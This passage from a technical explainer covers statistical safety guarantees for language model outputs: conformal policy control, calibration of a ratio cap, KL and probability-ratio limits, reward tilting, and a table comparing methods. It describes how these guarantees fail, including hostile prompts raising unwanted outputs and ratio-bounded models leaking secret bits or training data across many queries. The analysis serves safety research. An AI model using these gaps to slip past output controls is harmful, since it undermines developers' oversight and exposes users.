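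min( π(y | x), β × π₀(y | x) ).

The cap β controls how far the combined policy can move from the safe one. The table shows an example with three kinds of reply.

| Reply | Safe policy | β = 1 | β = 2 | Optimized policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Ask your pharmacist" | 90% | 66.7% | 50% | 20% |
| Specific, correct advice | 9% | 30% | 45% | 70% |
| Specific, wrong advice | 1% | 3.3% | 5% | 10% |

At β = 2, the capped weights are 0.20, 0.18 and 0.02. Dividing them by their total, 0.40, gives the percentages in the table. Because of this rescaling, wrong advice is five times as common as under the safe policy, although β is only 2. Setting β to 0.2 or lower would reproduce the safe policy, and setting it to 10 or higher would reproduce the optimized one. Software can sample the combined policy by drawing outputs from the optimized one and accepting each with probability min(1, β × π₀/π).

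To choose β, the developer collects outputs from the safe policy and labels each one as harmful or harmless. From these calibration data, the developer can also estimate the average harm at other values of β, by giving more weight to the outputs each value would make more common. The estimate includes one imaginary output with the worst possible harm and the largest plausible weight, in case the next output is worse than any in the data. Starting from the safe policy, the software raises β until the weighted average exceeds the risk limit, then keeps the last value that passed.

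If α is the risk limit and B is the greatest harm one output can cause, Prinster and colleagues prove that the average harm is at most

α + max(α, B − α) × ε,

where ε measures how sensitive β is to the data, as the average relative change when one calibration example replaces another. With a limit of 4 percent, B = 1 and ε = 0.05, the guarantee is 8.8 percent. Only if β hardly depends on any single example is the guarantee close to the chosen limit.

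The theorem also assumes that the safe policy meets the limit, that new prompts come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, and that the weights are exact. Exact weights are too slow to compute, so the implementation estimates them.

This kind of guarantee is poorly suited to very rare failures. With n calibration examples, the imaginary worst case carries at least 1/(n + 1) of the weight. If any harmful output counts as 1, a limit of one in a million therefore requires at least 999,999 examples.

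The experiments used much looser limits. In one, models chose new data points to learn from while avoiding a forbidden region. The method kept violations at the 20 percent target on three data sets, sometimes with lower prediction error than an uncontrolled model. In another, a 14-million-parameter language model proposed sequences in an artificial version of molecule design. Without control, more than 80 percent of its proposals became infeasible. Limiting infeasible proposals to somewhat above 60 percent slightly improved the results, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts.

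The experiment closest to chatbot use tested a related calibration method rather than the cap on the policy. The method removed claims from GPT-3.5-Turbo's medical answers when the claims' confidence scores were too low. The share of remaining claims that were false stayed at or below the target, and the method kept at least as many true claims as the alternatives did.

A low average risk can also be unevenly distributed. *Conformal Policy Learning with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (Jin and Egami, 2026) gives the example of a treatment that improves the average outcome by helping 60 percent of people, but harms the other 40 percent by the same amount. A chatbot with a 1 percent average failure rate could give dangerous advice every time to one customer in 100. A hostile user can cause this failure deliberately by writing the right prompt, so a limit on average risk doesn't protect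 against attacks.

Even a harmless change in the questions can invalidate the calibration, as it can for Einbinder and colleagues' limit on unnecessary interventions. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) studies systems that decline to answer when they are too uncertain. When the researchers moved from one collection of general-knowledge questions to another, the system could not answer any of the new questions within its risk limit under any calibration strategy they used. Recalibrating takes new data, and 25 examples are too few to establish a 10 percent error limit at 95 percent confidence. Even a perfect score would not be enough, because a system with a 10 percent error rate would get all 25 right about 7 percent of the time.

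### Closeness to a reference model

A small divergence from the base model can show that a method has preserved most of that model's behavior, but it guarantees safety only if the base model is already safe. The kind of divergence also matters. As in the earlier example, a KL limit of 1 nat lets a one-in-a-billion output rise to about 6 percent, while a limit on the largest probability ratio would prevent such a large increase.

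Vyas and colleagues prove a bound for KL divergence by also assuming that the logarithm of the ratio is nearly always close to its average. They add δ, the probability that it isn't, to the bound. In the one-in-a-billion example, δ would be about 6 percent, so the bound would allow the jump that the developer wants to prevent.

Even a strict limit on the ratio can fail over a series of prompts. Suppose a safe model answers yes or no at random, and a second model can give each answer at most twice the probability that the safe model does. The second model could then answer every question correctly, since 1 is twice 0.5. After 100 questions, it could have revealed 100 bits of a secret text, which the safe model would guess with probability 2^(−100). Cohen (2025), in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, uses this weakness to prove that models meeting Vyas and colleagues' definition can still let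 users recover training data word for word. He also constructs a case in which a single prompt describing only a work's ideas is enough to do this.

### What a tilt alone can promise

An exact tilt's average reward is never below the base model's, and its KL divergence is at most λ times the gain in average reward. Both bounds hold because the tilt's J is at least as high as the base model's. They apply only to the measured reward.

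An exact tilt also guarantees that the odds of an unwanted output fall by a factor of at least e^(λg), provided every unwanted output has at least g more energy than every acceptable one. If even one kind of dangerous reply has too little energy, this condition fails and the guarantee doesn't cover that kind of reply.

The bound also depends on the prompt. In the earlier example with a yes/no score, a tilt at λ = 6.91 reduced unwanted outputs from one in 1,000 to one in a million. If a hostile prompt raises the base model's rate to 99 percent, the same tilt reduces that rate only to 9 percent.

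Training usually only approximates the tilt, and even a close approximation does not secure this guarantee. For example, suppose the reward is yes/no and a tilt with λ = 6.91 produces unwanted outputs once in a million times. A trained model that produces them 1 percent of the time, but otherwise keeps the right proportions, falls only 0.012 short of the maximum value of J, on a reward scale from 0 to 1. A model can therefore score almost perfectly in training and still fail 10,000 times as often as the formula predicts. Exact rejection sampling of the tilt avoids this gap where it is practical.

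The table compares the guarantees, with separate rows for exact and trained tilts and for the two special forms of rejection.

| Method | Guarantee | Main assumption | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact tilting | Divides the odds of unwanted outputs by a known factor | The scores separate unwanted outputs from acceptable ones | Unwanted outputs remain possible, and hostile prompts make them more common |
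| Training toward a tilt | No useful bound on rare outputs | Training reaches the target, which it rarely does exactly | The model gives more unwanted outputs than the formula predicts, or loses variety |
| Rejection with a checker | Every delivered output passes the check, for any prompt | The checker matches the developer's real requirement | Harm that the checker misses gets through, or the system refuses to answer |
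| Rejection with VALID | Limits the probability of each off-topic reply, for any prompt | The guide gives off-topic replies very low probabilities | Harmful on-topic replies get through, and many small bounds add up to no limit |
| Conformal policy control | Keeps average risk near a chosen limit | New prompts resemble the calibration data, and the safe policy meets the limit | Risk concentrates on certain prompts, or the prompts change |
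| Constrained decoding | Every completed output follows the rule, for any prompt | The mask enforces the rule exactly, and the rule captures the harm | Harmful text follows the rule, output never finishes, or masking distorts the distribution |
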